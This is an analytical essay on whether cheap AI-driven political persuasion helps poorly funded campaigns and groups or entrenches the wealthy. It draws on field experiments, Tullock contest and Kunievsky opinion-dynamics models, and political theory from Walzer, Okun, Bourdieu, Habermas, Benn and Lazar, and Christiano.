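Money may have a poor record because voters are hard to persuade, or because campaigns have been bad at persuading them. Kalla and Broockman's own work gives some support to the second explanation. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) describes how Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to find out which voters responded, then sent its canvassers to similar people. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polling, experience and intuition. That is about 45 times the usual rate of one in 800. The method didn't find persuadable groups in every election, and only a large and sophisticated campaign could afford it. AI could make the repeated testing cheaper, though a campaign would still need enough voters to answer its surveys.

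A later study gives another reason to think better methods could work. In *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, Broockman and Kalla tested 291 messages on 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential campaign. They asked whether persuasion fails because voters stay loyal to their party whatever they learn, or because campaigns tell them too little that is new. The results favoured the second explanation. A canvasser with a fixed script often repeats what a voter already knows, whereas a chatbot can ask what the voter thinks and look for a fact they haven't heard. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) have since found, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, that leading AI models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments.

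But a better argument helps only with people who will listen to it. If the Wisconsin chatbot had changed the votes of 10% of the roughly 10,000 people who replied to it, which would be a remarkable success, that would be 1,000 votes, or about one for every 1,100 people it texted. That is lower than the rate Kalla and Broockman call zero. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, add that experiments probably overstate what campaigns achieve, because they isolate one message from the noise of a real election or take place when voters aren't thinking much about their party.

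A rich buyer could try to get attention by buying a source that people already use. Simon and Altay's own account of trust suggests why this might work. People quickly accepted that Russia had attacked Ukraine in 2022 because they trusted the journalists who reported it. Simon and Altay reply that reputation protects audiences, since using AI to mislead them and being caught "would be a death sentence for most news sources". They concede that an AI company could deliberately bias its own chatbot, though they expect the public to notice all but the subtlest attempts. Nyhan and colleagues have a similar worry about governments. In these cases the buyer pays for control of a trusted source, and the low price of AI-written messages matters much less.

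The sceptics therefore have good evidence that more of the usual contact, at a lower price, will not change many votes in a general election. Their evidence is much weaker for ballot measures, for candidates voters barely know and for a method that finds the right fact for each person. We also can't learn much from it about slow changes in what people believe, because most of the experiments ended within a few months.

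An experiment could prove them wrong about elections. Researchers would randomly choose which voters a chatbot contacts in the last two months of a general election, without paying anyone to take part. They would measure how people actually voted and count everyone the campaign tried to reach, including those who deleted the message. An effect clearly above 0.55 percentage points, the top of Kalla and Broockman's range, would refute the claim that such contact does almost nothing, especially if it appeared again in other elections and when both sides used chatbots. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a percentage point, researchers would need to know the votes of about 157,000 people in each group, or somewhat fewer if they already knew how those people tended to vote.

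## The view that cheap persuasion helps those with less money

Optimists about AI in politics usually point first to people who have hardly any campaign. A first-time candidate for a county board, or a few dozen residents fighting a planning application, may have nobody to write leaflets, study voter data or draft an amendment. They also tend to be in contests where the sceptics' evidence is weakest, such as races between candidates whom voters barely know. If AI can do the work of even a mediocre writer and analyst, they may gain more from it than a presidential campaign that already employs good ones.

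In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Bailey and Torres (2025) expect cheap chatbots to provide personal contact with voters that used to require a large budget and staff. Campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle, and with chatbots, those with little money "may no longer face the same structural disadvantages". Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026) also suggests that insurgents could compete with well-financed incumbents, but it warns that deepfakes and anonymous disinformation get cheaper too.

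Bailey and Torres rely on experiments in which people had already agreed to talk to a chatbot. A small campaign has to find such people first. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent $199.74 on advertisements and got 55 conversations, at $3.63 each. Running the model cost about five cents a conversation. At those prices a candidate with $1,000 could have about 272 conversations, and free AI would raise that only to 275. Comparing the chatbot with human labour gives more support to the view that cheap persuasion helps those with less money, because without the chatbot the candidate would also need somebody to hold the conversations.

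### Writers, analysts and lobbyists for people who can't hire them

Small campaigns are short of time as well as money. Schneier on Security's *Just Wait Until Trump Is a Chatbot* calls language models "a printing press for time", because a canvasser may have to spend two hours visiting 50 homes to find one voter willing to talk. Many local candidates have no canvassers. Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns* reports that the Pipeline Fund, which supports progressive candidates, surveyed nearly 1,000 local Democrats after their campaigns and found that 49% had received only some, very little or none of the help they needed.

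There is some evidence that AI saves these campaigns work. In 2023 the non-profit Tech for Campaigns tested Google's Bard chatbot on fundraising emails in Virginia. According to *Democratic Campaigns Expand Use of AI Tools for Outreach and Fundraising*, emails that Bard drafted and people reviewed raised 3.5 times more per hour of work than emails that staff wrote alone. They may have raised more per hour only because staff finished them faster, not because each email raised more. But a candidate who writes emails after work has few hours to spare, and could use the time saved to meet voters.

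In *Accept Personal AI Use but Oppose Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), Sean Boyle describes the same benefit from his own experience. He moderates PA Data Center Accountability, a Facebook page for people who oppose large data centres in rural Pennsylvania. He works night shifts in logistics and runs the page on his days off, with "no budget and no staff". He uses AI to clean up his dictated drafts, organise his research and make images, and says this lets him publish regularly on behalf of communities "that cannot afford a Philadelphia law firm". The facts, arguments and sources are his own, so the help he gets from AI is closer to that of an editor and a designer than that of a lawyer.

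Gizmodo's *Some Locals Are Using AI to Protest Against Data Centers* describes two women in Ohio who use AI to oppose data centres. Jessica Sharp, a social worker, uses it to transcribe meetings and learn legal research, and Jessica Baker, an estate agent, writes public records requests with ChatGPT. Sharp thinks she is trying to catch up with opponents who have had years to prepare. Local opposition led to four times as many data centre cancellations last year as the year before, though nobody has shown that AI was the reason.

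Candace Moix and Julie Lin built MyCapitol.ai, a free service for lobbying Congress. Moix had worked with Senate staff and had seen that industry lobbyists knew far better than small advocacy groups whom to approach in Congress. According to the Congressional Data Coalition's *MyCapitol.ai, a digital advocacy platform*, users can track bills, see what lobbyists and donors are working on, and have a language model draft letters, policy briefs and sample bill text. The service can also help them find a legislator likely to support their proposal, so it replaces a good part of a lobbyist's research.

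Larger charities report a similar benefit in analysis. Nayid Orozco of Mercy Corps, an aid organisation, told Anthropic that AI lets its teams do things they "were never going to be resourced to do", such as drawing lessons from large bodies of evidence. Anthropic sells the product and published the interview, so the account is likely to be favourable.

In principle, scattered groups have the most to gain. Domestic workers, for instance, work in separate private homes, which makes it hard for them to organise. Wong, Brine and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 visit to Silicon Valley by leaders and elected worker representatives of the National Domestic Workers Alliance. The visitors heard that AI could worsen the imbalance between workers and employers, but they also began to think about how workers could use it for their own aims.

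Chatbots may even give a careful candidate a new way to beat a richer one. Higher Ground Labs found that chatbots answering questions about California's 2026 primary relied heavily on local non-profit newsrooms, public Facebook posts and the state's page of candidate statements (*A debrief from Higher Ground's California Primary AI Debrief*, 2026). Only one of the four candidates for governor it tracked had put a statement on that page. A candidate who fills in such pages thoroughly could reach voters who ask a chatbot for advice, at least until other candidates do the same.

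### The cost of starting a campaign and the cost of running it

Most of these examples concern fixed costs, which a group must pay before it can reach any voters and which stay the same however many it contacts. These may include research, legal advice, a designer and a website. Running costs grow with the number of voters contacted.

Suppose a campaign costs $50,000 to start. A residents' group with $10,000 can't run one, while a developer with $100,000 can, and has $50,000 left to spend on contacting people. If AI reduces the starting cost to $1,000, the group has $9,000 left for contact and the developer has $99,000. If influence is proportional to spending on contact, the group's share rises from zero to about 8%.

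In general, if the group has m, the developer has M and starting costs F, the group's share is

(m − F) / (m + M − 2F).

When starting is free, this comes to 9%, the group's share of the money. Cheaper entry can therefore bring a poor group up to its share of all the money but no further. It also nearly doubles what the developer can spend on contact. Still, 8% can be worth much more than nothing, because a planning committee may need to hear only once that the proposed site floods.

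The gain is larger when many small groups are on the same side. Ten residents' groups with $10,000 each could not run separate campaigns if each cost $50,000 to start. They could pool their money and match the developer, but only if they found each other, agreed on a message and trusted somebody with the bank account. A starting cost of $1,000 reduces their need to organise, because each group can run its own campaign. Together they would have $90,000 left to spend against the developer's $99,000, or 48% of the total.

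AI doesn't lower every barrier to participation. When an American electricity company asks its regulator for permission to raise prices, the process is lopsided, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *New Economic Liberties Brief Reveals How Lawmakers Can Intervene Against Utility Rate*. The company pays for lawyers, private research and expert testimony. The public cannot take part in the hearings where expert witnesses are cross-examined, and in most states the regulator does not formally consider public comments when it decides. A chatbot can help a customer understand the filing, but it doesn't get them into those hearings. Meanwhile, the consultancy EY promotes generative AI to utilities for preparing such filings.

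In Britain, a service called Objector charges £45 to write a formal objection to a planning application. Its founders say they want to "level the playing field". eWeek's *How AI Is Fueling a New Wave of Nimbyism* also quotes critics who fear that such tools could bring the planning system to a halt. Even if the system copes, an official who gets 500 well-drafted objections instead of 20 will probably give each less time, so the first residents to use the service may benefit much more than later ones.

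Novelty is also unlikely to remain a source of publicity, because reporters will probably stop writing about robot callers once they are common. The Social Science Research Council describes several early campaigns that experimented openly with AI, including that of Shamaine Daniels, a Pennsylvania candidate who used a robot caller with a synthetic voice. All of these campaigns attracted wide media coverage but lost.

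### What a larger budget buys

Influence may not be proportional to spending, as the developer example assumes. Gordon Tullock, the economist who asked why there was so little money in American politics, also devised a simple model of contests that covers other possibilities. In a Tullock contest, if side i spends xᵢ, its share is

xᵢʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ).

The share can represent a portion of influence or a chance of winning. The exponent r measures how strongly the result depends on spending. With two sides, the ratio of their shares equals the ratio of their budgets raised to the power r. If one side has nine times as much money as the other, its share is 3 times as large when r is 0.5 and 27 times as large when r is 1.5.

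| r | Richer side's share | Poorer side's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 4% |

When r is zero, money makes no difference and each side gets half. When r is very large, the contest resembles an auction in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder takes everything. The residents' group, with $9,000 against $99,000, would get 23% if r were 0.5 and less than 3% if r were 1.5. The levelling argument therefore holds only if r is low and entry is cheap.

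The value of r may well be below one, because a campaign contacts its most promising voters first and a voter learns less from the tenth message than from the first. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) builds these diminishing returns into a model of a campaign in 543 constituencies, where contact shifts the vote in proportion to the square root of spending. Nine times the contact then moves the vote three times as far, as in a Tullock contest with an r of 0.5. The book cites Kalla and Broockman to support the square-root assumption, but their experiments mostly compared contact with no contact, so they show little about the exact shape of the curve.

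In the same model, however, spending more also helps a campaign learn. Each contact produces data about who answered and who changed their mind, which reduces the campaign's uncertainty about that constituency. A campaign that spends more this month can therefore spend more effectively next month. If AI lets campaigns learn faster from replies, the advantage of a large budget could grow over time even though each extra message achieves less than the one before.

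Diminishing returns also protect the residents only if the developer has to act as a single group. Suppose r is 0.5 and the developer splits its $100,000 among ten groups that appear independent, each of which pays $1,000 to start. Each then has $9,000 left, the same as the residents' group, and the residents' share drops from 23% to 9%. High starting costs used to discourage splitting money this way, but low ones make it affordable. The tactic works as long as the audience doesn't find out who is paying.

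### When the price falls for both sides

Now suppose that a message costs p and that two sides with budgets M₁ and M₂ spend all their money on messages. The first side's share is

(M₁/p)ʳ / [(M₁/p)ʳ + (M₂/p)ʳ] = M₁ʳ / (M₁ʳ + M₂ʳ).

The price cancels out, so if it falls by 99%, both sides send 100 times as many messages and neither gains an advantage. The volunteer-hours example came out differently only because volunteers were already free, so lower prices reduced the cost of paid hours but not of volunteer hours.

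Cheaper messages would not necessarily save the two sides money. In the usual version of Tullock's contest, each side decides how much to spend on winning a prize worth V. If the two are otherwise equal and r, which measures how strongly spending affects the chance of winning, is no more than 2, each spends rV/4 whatever a message costs. When messages get cheaper, each side sends more of them for the same total. For a prize worth $1 million, each side spends $125,000 when r is 0.5 and $375,000 when r is 1.5.

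AI changes the balance between the two sides if it alters r or if one side gets more from each dollar than the other. Suppose the richer side has nine times the budget and a system that makes each of its dollars as effective as two. Its share rises from 90% to 95% when r is 1, and from 75% to 81% when r is 0.5. If instead the poorer side has a system that makes each of its dollars as effective as three, the richer side's share falls from 90% to 75% when r is 1.

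Small campaigns may have had such an advantage for a while. Campaigns & Elections cites a University of Texas at Austin report which found that local campaigns were more likely than national ones to use generative AI, largely because big campaigns were more cautious. That caution seems to be fading. In surveys by the political consultants' trade association (AAPC, 2026), the share of consultants who thought AI had played a significant or moderate role in campaigns over the past year rose from 52% in 2025 to 76% in 2026. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee already uses AI to make advertisements, analyse data and find small donors, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) expects members of Congress in safe seats to use these tools too, so challengers may no longer benefit from incumbents campaigning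 lightly.

For now, basic access is cheap. Filings from Collin Allred's suspended Senate campaign in Texas list $191.88 in spending on an AI transcription service, according to Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs*. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that 39 congressional candidates had paid for OpenAI subscriptions, even though leading AI companies limit how campaigns may use their products. If the companies enforced those limits strictly, a rich campaign could probably pay a specialist firm to build an alternative. How much a poor campaign would lose depends partly on whether small models can be made persuasive.

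A bigger budget doesn't always silence the other side. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by technology executives and investors who want lighter regulation of AI, has raised more than $100 million and intervened in nearly 30 races. After the June 2026 primaries, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) judged that candidates who favoured AI safety rules were "far from silenced", and noted that the industry's spending had made AI a more visible issue. That visibility could help the industry's opponents, a possibility the Tullock contest leaves out because spending in it never helps an opponent. Being heard is still a much weaker result than winning, and a few primaries aren't enough to estimate r.

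### Kunievsky's model of elites that plan ahead

The Tullock contest also ends after one round. In practice, winning an argument this year changes the public opinion that next year's argument starts from. Kunievsky models an elite that plans for this change, but does not give the elite a budget.

In each period the world is in state 1 with probability π and in state 0 otherwise. The elite wants policy 1 in state 1 and policy 0 in state 0. For example, it might want higher tariffs in some years and lower tariffs in others. A proportion p of the public supports policy 1. Under majority rule, policy 1 goes ahead if p is above one half, policy 0 goes ahead if p is below one half, and the elite can choose if p is exactly one half. Getting its way is again worth H to the elite, and moving opinion from p to p′ costs c(p′ − p), the same in both directions.

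With two periods and one elite, the elite observes the state s and chooses p′ to maximise

H·1{y(p′) = s} − c(p′ − p) + β[πV₁(p′) + (1 − π)V₀(p′)].

Here y(p′) is the policy that is implemented, and 1{…} equals one if that policy matches the state and zero if it doesn't. V₁ and V₀ are what the elite can expect in the second period if the state is 1 or 0, and β is the weight the elite gives to the future.

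Kunievsky solves the second period first. With no future left to plan for, the elite buys a bare majority if it needs one and can get it for less than H. Let Δ be the largest shift worth buying, so that c(Δ) = H. In the first period, the best choice always satisfies

|p′ − ½| ≤ |p − ½|.

The elite never leaves opinion further from an even split than it was before. Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull". He measures polarization by how evenly opinion divides, not by how much the two camps dislike each other.

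The pull towards an even split can lead an elite to weaken its own majority. Suppose shifting opinion by x costs 25Hx² and the future counts as much as the present. The elite wants policy 0 today, and 60% of people already support it. If the elite does nothing, there is a 50% chance that it will want policy 1 next time and have to pay 0.25H to move opinion ten points, so its expected cost is 0.125H. If it spends a little now to cut support for policy 0 to about 56.7%, its expected cost over both periods falls to 0.083H, because a later switch to policy 1 would cost less. Kunievsky proves that the pull persists over an infinite horizon, and that the elite moves faster towards an even split when persuasion gets cheaper.

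A second elite changes the calculation. Elite A still wants policy to match the state, while elite B always wants the opposite, and they take turns in power. An even split is now dangerous for A because B can tip it just as cheaply. In the two-period version, A has four options. It can leave opinion alone, move it to one half, or move it to one of two "semi-lock" points, ½ − Δ and ½ + Δ, where B would have to pay at least H to overturn the majority and so won't bother. If the state is 1 today, moving to the upper point is worth

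H − c(½ + Δ − p) + βπH.

The last term is the probability that A still wants policy 1 next period and B has left it in place. With the same costs as before, Δ is 20 points, so support for policy 1 is safe from B at 70%. If support is 60% today, A can pay 0.25H to raise it to 70% and gain an expected 0.5H next period.

If persuasion becomes three-quarters cheaper for both elites, B can move opinion twice as far and A needs 90% support to be safe. Raising support from 60% to 90% would cost A 0.56H, more than the 0.5H it would bring. If persuasion becomes more than 84% cheaper, even unanimous support wouldn't make A safe. Kunievsky's calculations for a contest of 600 periods show a similar pattern. Rivals may keep the public fairly united when persuasion is expensive, because neither can afford to undo the other's work, but they both pull it towards an even split when persuasion is cheap.

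These results depend on several assumptions. Majority rule makes an even split in opinion extremely valuable, because a single vote can then decide the policy. If policy changed gradually with opinion, an even split would be much less valuable. A single elite is also assumed to be unsure of its future aims. If it were certain of them, it would have no need to insure against a change. Finally, opinion is assumed to stay where an elite leaves it until somebody pays to move it again. If people drifted back to their old views, an elite would have to keep paying to hold a semi-lock point.

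The assumptions in Kunievsky's model that matter most for the levelling argument are about who can persuade. Only the elite in power can move opinion in its own period, both elites face the same costs, and the public has no campaigns of its own. The model therefore leaves out cases such as a residents' group that finds a cheap writer. Its results describe what cheap persuasion does when elites have it, but they don't show whether poorer groups would gain from having it too.

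The model can, however, be adapted to unequal access. A's majority is safe when B cannot afford to overturn it. Suppose A still pays the original cost to move opinion but B pays four times as much, perhaps because it cannot get the best systems. B can then afford to move opinion by only ten points, so A is safe with 60% support, while B needs 70%.

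## What is protected when money cannot buy influence

In the models of Tullock and Kunievsky, people spend money on influence whenever it pays. Whether money should buy influence is a separate question. Theorists who say no give different reasons, which lead to different worries about AI.

### Walzer's separate spheres

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods should be distributed by different rules. Medical care should go to people who are ill, prizes to those who earn them, and luxuries to anyone who wants to pay. Political power should go to citizens who can persuade other citizens.

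Walzer distinguishes monopoly from dominance. A group has a monopoly if it holds most of one good. The good is dominant if holding it also lets people obtain other goods. A collector who owns nearly every rare stamp in the country has a monopoly that hardly matters to anyone else. If stamps could also buy court verdicts, university places and seats in parliament, everyone would have reason to care who owned them. Money is the usual example of a dominant good. Walzer would rather stop it from buying everything else than share it out more equally. Kennedy's *Kinds of Inequality* discusses an interview in which Walzer isn't bothered by rich people's rare books and longer holidays, only by wealth that counts in every other part of life.

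Societies limit dominance with what Walzer calls blocked exchanges, sales that law or custom forbids. The blog post *Spheres of Justice #6* (merjet46, 2019) summarises his list, which includes human beings, criminal justice, marriage rights, exemption from jury duty, and political power and influence. Citizens may not sell their votes, and officials may not sell their decisions. Such bans can be narrow. America PAC, for example, paid for petition signatures in Wisconsin.

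Walzer accepts that some people will have more influence than others. In a passage quoted in *Spheres of Justice 3* (merjet46, 2019), he sees nothing wrong with the grip that "persuasive and helpful men and women" have on political power, but he considers it tyranny when they use that power to obtain other goods. Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, reads the theory as a defence of equal freedom from domination. On this reading, some people may be richer or more influential than others, provided that nobody's advantage in one area of life lets them rule other people in the rest.

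AI poses a problem for this view, because a rich person who has never persuaded anyone can now pay for software that does. Politicians have long hired speechwriters, but they had to find good ones who were willing to help. If Walzer is right, we should object to bought persuasion even when every argument is sound, because the buyer has paid for the ability to persuade that was supposed to qualify someone for power.

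Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, thinks Walzer is mistaken to sort goods mainly by whether money can buy them. Political speech illustrates the problem. The economist Arthur Okun (2016), in *Rights and Dollars*, a chapter he wrote in the 1970s, observes that even a letter to a congressman takes a postage stamp. A society can't keep all money out of persuasion, so it needs a way to tell which payments are wrong.

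### Why nobody may sell a vote

James Tobin, another economist, asked in a 1970 article which goods a society should distribute more equally than income, and gave votes as one example. Okun quotes his remark that any good second-year graduate student could prove that a market in votes would benefit both buyers and sellers. Tobin opposed such a market anyway, because it would concentrate power among the rich and destroy the legitimacy of the political process. *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (Dimand, 2003) explains that Tobin wanted to give poor people cash for most purposes and to distribute only a few essentials equally outside the market.

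Tobin's reasoning works best for goods in fixed supply. Bakers can bake more bread if people want it, but an election has the same number of votes however much people bid for them. People's attention is similarly limited.

Okun uses an example with three voters to show what the graduate student's proof leaves out. If Ann buys Bob's vote, she has two of the three votes, and Carl's becomes worthless even though he sold nothing. The harm comes from the winner-takes-all rule, which gives all the value to the deciding vote.

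But Ann could also win Bob's vote by persuading him, and Carl would be no better off, so his loss can't explain why we forbid buying votes but allow persuasion. Okun answers that a person who buys your vote buys power over you and part of your dignity. People in desperate need would also be the first to sell. Neither objection applies if Bob talks to Ann's chatbot and comes to agree with her, since he still has his vote and can change his mind before election day. The case against buying votes therefore doesn't automatically extend to buying persuasion.

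Okun did worry about some ways of paying for influence. He compares certain kinds of lobbying to "counterfeiting" votes, and describes two remedies. The government can give poorer people money for politics, which gives them some influence but doesn't limit the influence of the rich. Or it can make the counterfeiting less efficient, which he calls upside-down economics because economists usually want production to be more efficient. Cheap AI lobbying would have the opposite effect to this second remedy.

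He thought buying newspaper advertising was tolerable, unlike buying a legislator. He also guessed that the public's suspicion of big business nearly offset the advantage big business had in national debates. That suspicion protects people only if they know the message comes from a business.

Taxing the rich is an alternative to blocking what they can buy, as *On complex equality* (Arneson, 2016) argues against Walzer, though a society can do both. Walzer contrasts his own view with a "simple equality" in which everyone has the same money and everything is for sale. Okun doubted that taxes would be enough. He thought even the most ambitious progressive taxation would leave the billionaire Howard Hughes, who gave money to candidates of both parties, with plenty to spend on influence. Cheaper persuasion strengthens his point. If winning over a state costs $10 million, nobody can do it alone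 once taxes have reduced every fortune to $5 million. If the cost falls to $1 million, the same taxes no longer prevent it.

### How money becomes culture

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu studied how the rich turn money into influence that doesn't look bought. In *Forms of Capital* (2010), an essay he first published in the 1980s, he treats money as the basis of all other kinds of capital, including cultural capital (knowledge, taste, books, works of art and qualifications) and social capital (useful connections and group membership).

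Turning money into knowledge or a reputation takes time. A rich man can buy a library in an afternoon, but he needs years to become someone whose opinion of books other readers respect. Money helps a great deal, because it pays for schools and tutors and lets him study for years without earning, but he still has to do the learning himself.

Converting money into influence also works best when nobody calls it a purchase. Suppose a businessman gives to a museum for ten years, goes to its openings and gets to know the curators. They may come to respect him and invite him onto the board. If he had offered to pay for the seat, he might have got it, but not the respect. Disguising the purchase is risky, though, because the curators never promised him anything and may take his money and ignore him. CommunityData's *Communication and Social Networks (Fall 2023)/Bourdieu summary* (2023) makes the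 general point that converting capital involves losses and that concealing the transfer increases the risk of loss.

AI shortens the conversion of money into cultural influence when the buyer needs only a piece of writing. Bourdieu noted that money is enough to own a machine, but that using it takes knowledge, so the owner must learn or hire people who have learned. A language model already contains much of this knowledge. A donor can order an essay in the style of a literary critic without knowing a critic or having read much. The essay won't help the donor hold a conversation with curators. Such essays may also become less impressive, because an essay that anyone can produce is no longer a sign of education.

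AI may also make disguise easier. Any of the fifty ghostwriters a campaign employs might talk to a reporter, and replacing them with software means only a few people need to know.

### A currency or an argument

In a 1963 essay, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons treated influence as a medium of exchange like money. A banknote has no use of its own, but people accept it because they trust that they can exchange it for things that do. Similarly, a patient accepts a respected doctor's advice without checking the evidence. A person with a high reputation can use it to persuade people on many subjects, or lend it to an association whose leaders then speak for all the members. Influence can also undergo inflation. If people keep making claims they can't back up, listeners discount what everyone tells them. In a deflation, listeners refuse to take anything on trust.

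Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher, argued in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) that influence does not work like money. Money can replace discussion, since a shopper and a grocer can trade without agreeing about anything but the price, whereas influence can only shorten it. A patient trusts a doctor because he assumes that she could give good reasons for her advice if he asked, and he will stop trusting her if she can't. Influence therefore depends on reasons that people can accept or reject. In later work, Habermas added that people with money can manipulate public opinion but cannot buy it openly, because opinions that gained prominence through hidden funding lose credibility once the public learns about it.

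Habermas's account fits how software persuades people. In the experiment reported by PsyPost, messages were equally persuasive whether they were labeled as coming from an AI or an expert. If influence worked like a currency, the expert label should have made them more persuasive. The participants seem to have responded to what the messages said.

But Habermas assumed that reasons would be a check on money, and a chatbot's owner can pay to produce large numbers of them. A developer's chatbot might tell residents only true things about the jobs a new warehouse will bring and never mention floods. Residents can reject any of these arguments, but the developer has still decided which ones they hear, and neighbours without a chatbot may never get to tell them about the floods.

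Parsons's idea of inflation fits apparent public support better. If software can write a thousand letters to a legislator in a minute, the legislator has good reason to discount every letter, including one that took someone an evening to write. The senders of artificial letters can make up for this by sending more, but people who write their own can't easily do the same.

### Small effects on many people

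In 2021, Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, philosophers then at the Australian National University, used the term Automated Influence for AI that collects and analyses people's data to target them with messages or content meant to change their behaviour. Examples include targeted advertising and the recommendations on a social media site. Benn and Lazar distinguished the wrong that Automated Influence does to individuals from its effect on how power is distributed.

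They find the complaint that targeted advertisements harm individuals weaker than most critics do. Such an advertisement is unlikely to change what a particular person does. Someone it persuades to vote differently suffers little, because one vote almost never decides an election.

Their main concern is what they call stochastic manipulation, in which each message will probably fail but the total effect on a large population is substantial. Few individuals have much to complain about, yet a small number of people have gained power over everyone. Asking each voter for consent doesn't solve this, because a voter who refuses to talk to chatbots will still live under a government that other people's conversations helped to elect.

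Benn and Lazar add that automated influence can do harm even when it persuades nobody. If you believed that some of your fellow citizens were robots whom a central controller could reprogram at any time, you would have little reason to listen to what your fellow citizens said, even if few or none of them were robots. People who overestimate how easily software controls their neighbours may react in the same way. This is a problem for both critics and sellers of AI persuasion, since both have reasons to make it sound powerful.

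The two philosophers are less convincing when they write that automated influence has "surely" played a significant role in recent political upheaval. Kalla and Broockman's field experiments give little reason to be so sure about the effect of campaign messages. But the argument about power requires a much smaller effect, because a fraction of a percentage point can decide a close election.

### Who can understand and who can pay

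Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, is a different person from Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who formulated the strategy-stealing assumption. Thomas Christiano (2021), in *Algorithms, Manipulation, and Democracy*, starts from the principle that citizens should have equal shares of effective political power. If everyone were fully informed, equal votes and equal rights to speak and to run for office would be enough. In practice people also need informational power, which has two parts:

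- the ability to find and understand information about how politics affects one's interests and the common good
- the ability to spread information to others

The second part is expensive. He reports the usual view that most campaign funding comes from the richest tenth of the population, who on average support redistribution less than everyone else does.

He explains the first part with a simple model of two groups, Employers and Employees. Employers need to know about law and politics to do their jobs, so they learn about both without extra effort and then discuss them with friends who do similar work. Employees follow orders and have no such reason to learn. They are just as intelligent as Employers and may know that their wages are too low, but they know less about which policies would raise them. They also have less practice at judging conflicting sources, which makes them easier targets.

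Thomas Christiano defines manipulation narrowly. The sender must knowingly rely on a flaw in the recipient's reasoning, such as a false premise or a conclusion drawn too quickly, and the recipient would have decided differently without that flaw. On this definition, a chatbot that persuades someone with accurate information and sound arguments doesn't manipulate them. It may still increase inequality, because its owner has more power to spread information.

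Like Benn and Lazar, he points out that tiny effects add up. If a recommendation raises the chance of a purchase by one in a thousand, showing it to 10 million people produces 10,000 extra purchases. (He gives the chance as 0.001 percent, which would produce only 100.)

He calls his argument "extremely speculative" and cites research which found that algorithms did not yet have an outsized influence on politics. He was also writing about software that chose who would see a message, before chatbots could write one and answer questions about it. Chatbots might help his Employees, who could now ask what a tax bill would do to their wages. But under his model this help may be limited, because people who know little about a subject often don't realise what they need to ask, whereas a campaign's chatbot can raise a subject without being asked.

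### The case against the barriers

Okun wanted to keep some barriers between money and influence, but he concedes that societies have restricted markets more often to preserve the power of a few than to guarantee equal rights for the many. For example, money could not buy a position in a higher caste, membership of a guild or entailed land, which had to stay in the owner's family. A rich, ambitious merchant without a distinguished family would have gained from a freer market.

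Barriers to influence have protected people who were already well connected. Before the internet, anyone who wanted to reach the public usually had to get past an editor, who might reject a piece because it was bad or because the writer didn't know the right people. Party leaders had similar control over nominations, and in 1968 Hubert Humphrey became the Democratic candidate for president without competing in the primaries. Money gave outsiders another option, because a group whose views no editor would print could pay a printer, who didn't have to like those views.

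Bourdieu's work strengthens this objection. If money turns into cultural capital slowly and in ways that are hard to see, families who have been rich for generations have had the most time to convert it. Their children seem naturally cultivated, and people mistake what they inherited for talent. A rule that influence must go to the cultivated then excludes the newly rich but still lets these families benefit from their wealth unnoticed.

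The very rich have also been able to get around the barriers. In 1973 the brewer Joseph Coors gave $250,000 to help start the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. In 2013 Jeff Bezos bought The Washington Post for $250 million. Critics of the barriers can therefore argue that money could always buy influence, but at a price only the very rich could afford. If AI lowers that price, more people can pay it.

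This is a good argument against leaving the old gatekeepers in charge, but a weaker one for letting money replace them. Walzer objects to any advantage that carries over from one sphere to another, so he would agree that an editor who got the job through family connections has no right to it. Lowering the minimum price of influence also doesn't stop a billionaire from buying more of it than a shopkeeper.

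Buying a newspaper also differs from buying a fleet of chatbots because readers can find out who owns the paper and take that into account. Its journalists can argue with the owner, resign or tell a rival paper what the owner asked them to do. Many owners have got their way anyway, so this protection is only partial, but the owner of a fleet of chatbots faces even less resistance from staff.

### Whose protection is at stake

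Editors and party insiders have the weakest claim to be protected for their own sake, but some of what they do is worth keeping. An editor who checks facts protects readers as well as the editor's own position, and people who pay to bypass the editor also avoid that checking.

The very rich may also lose some of their advantage, because owning a newspaper is worth less if many other people can reach the same audience cheaply. The biggest winners could be people and companies with a few million dollars, which is too little to buy a newspaper but enough to pay for millions of messages.

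Paid writers, canvassers and organisers stand to lose wages and the power to refuse work. According to *Wealth, Power, and Equality* (2025), wealth gives people power over others because they can pay others to do what they want. A donor who replaces paid canvassers with software therefore has less power over canvassers, which on this view is an improvement. But the donor also no longer needs the canvassers' consent, and Kulveit and colleagues count that need as a safeguard for everyone else.

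Volunteers have a better claim than the gatekeepers. Under Walzer's rule, political power goes to people who can persuade their fellow citizens, and a volunteer who has earned the neighbours' trust has done so without paying. Cheap persuasion doesn't take this trust away, though that trust may account for less of the total influence. But admired volunteers can be wrong, and some people volunteer for demagogues.

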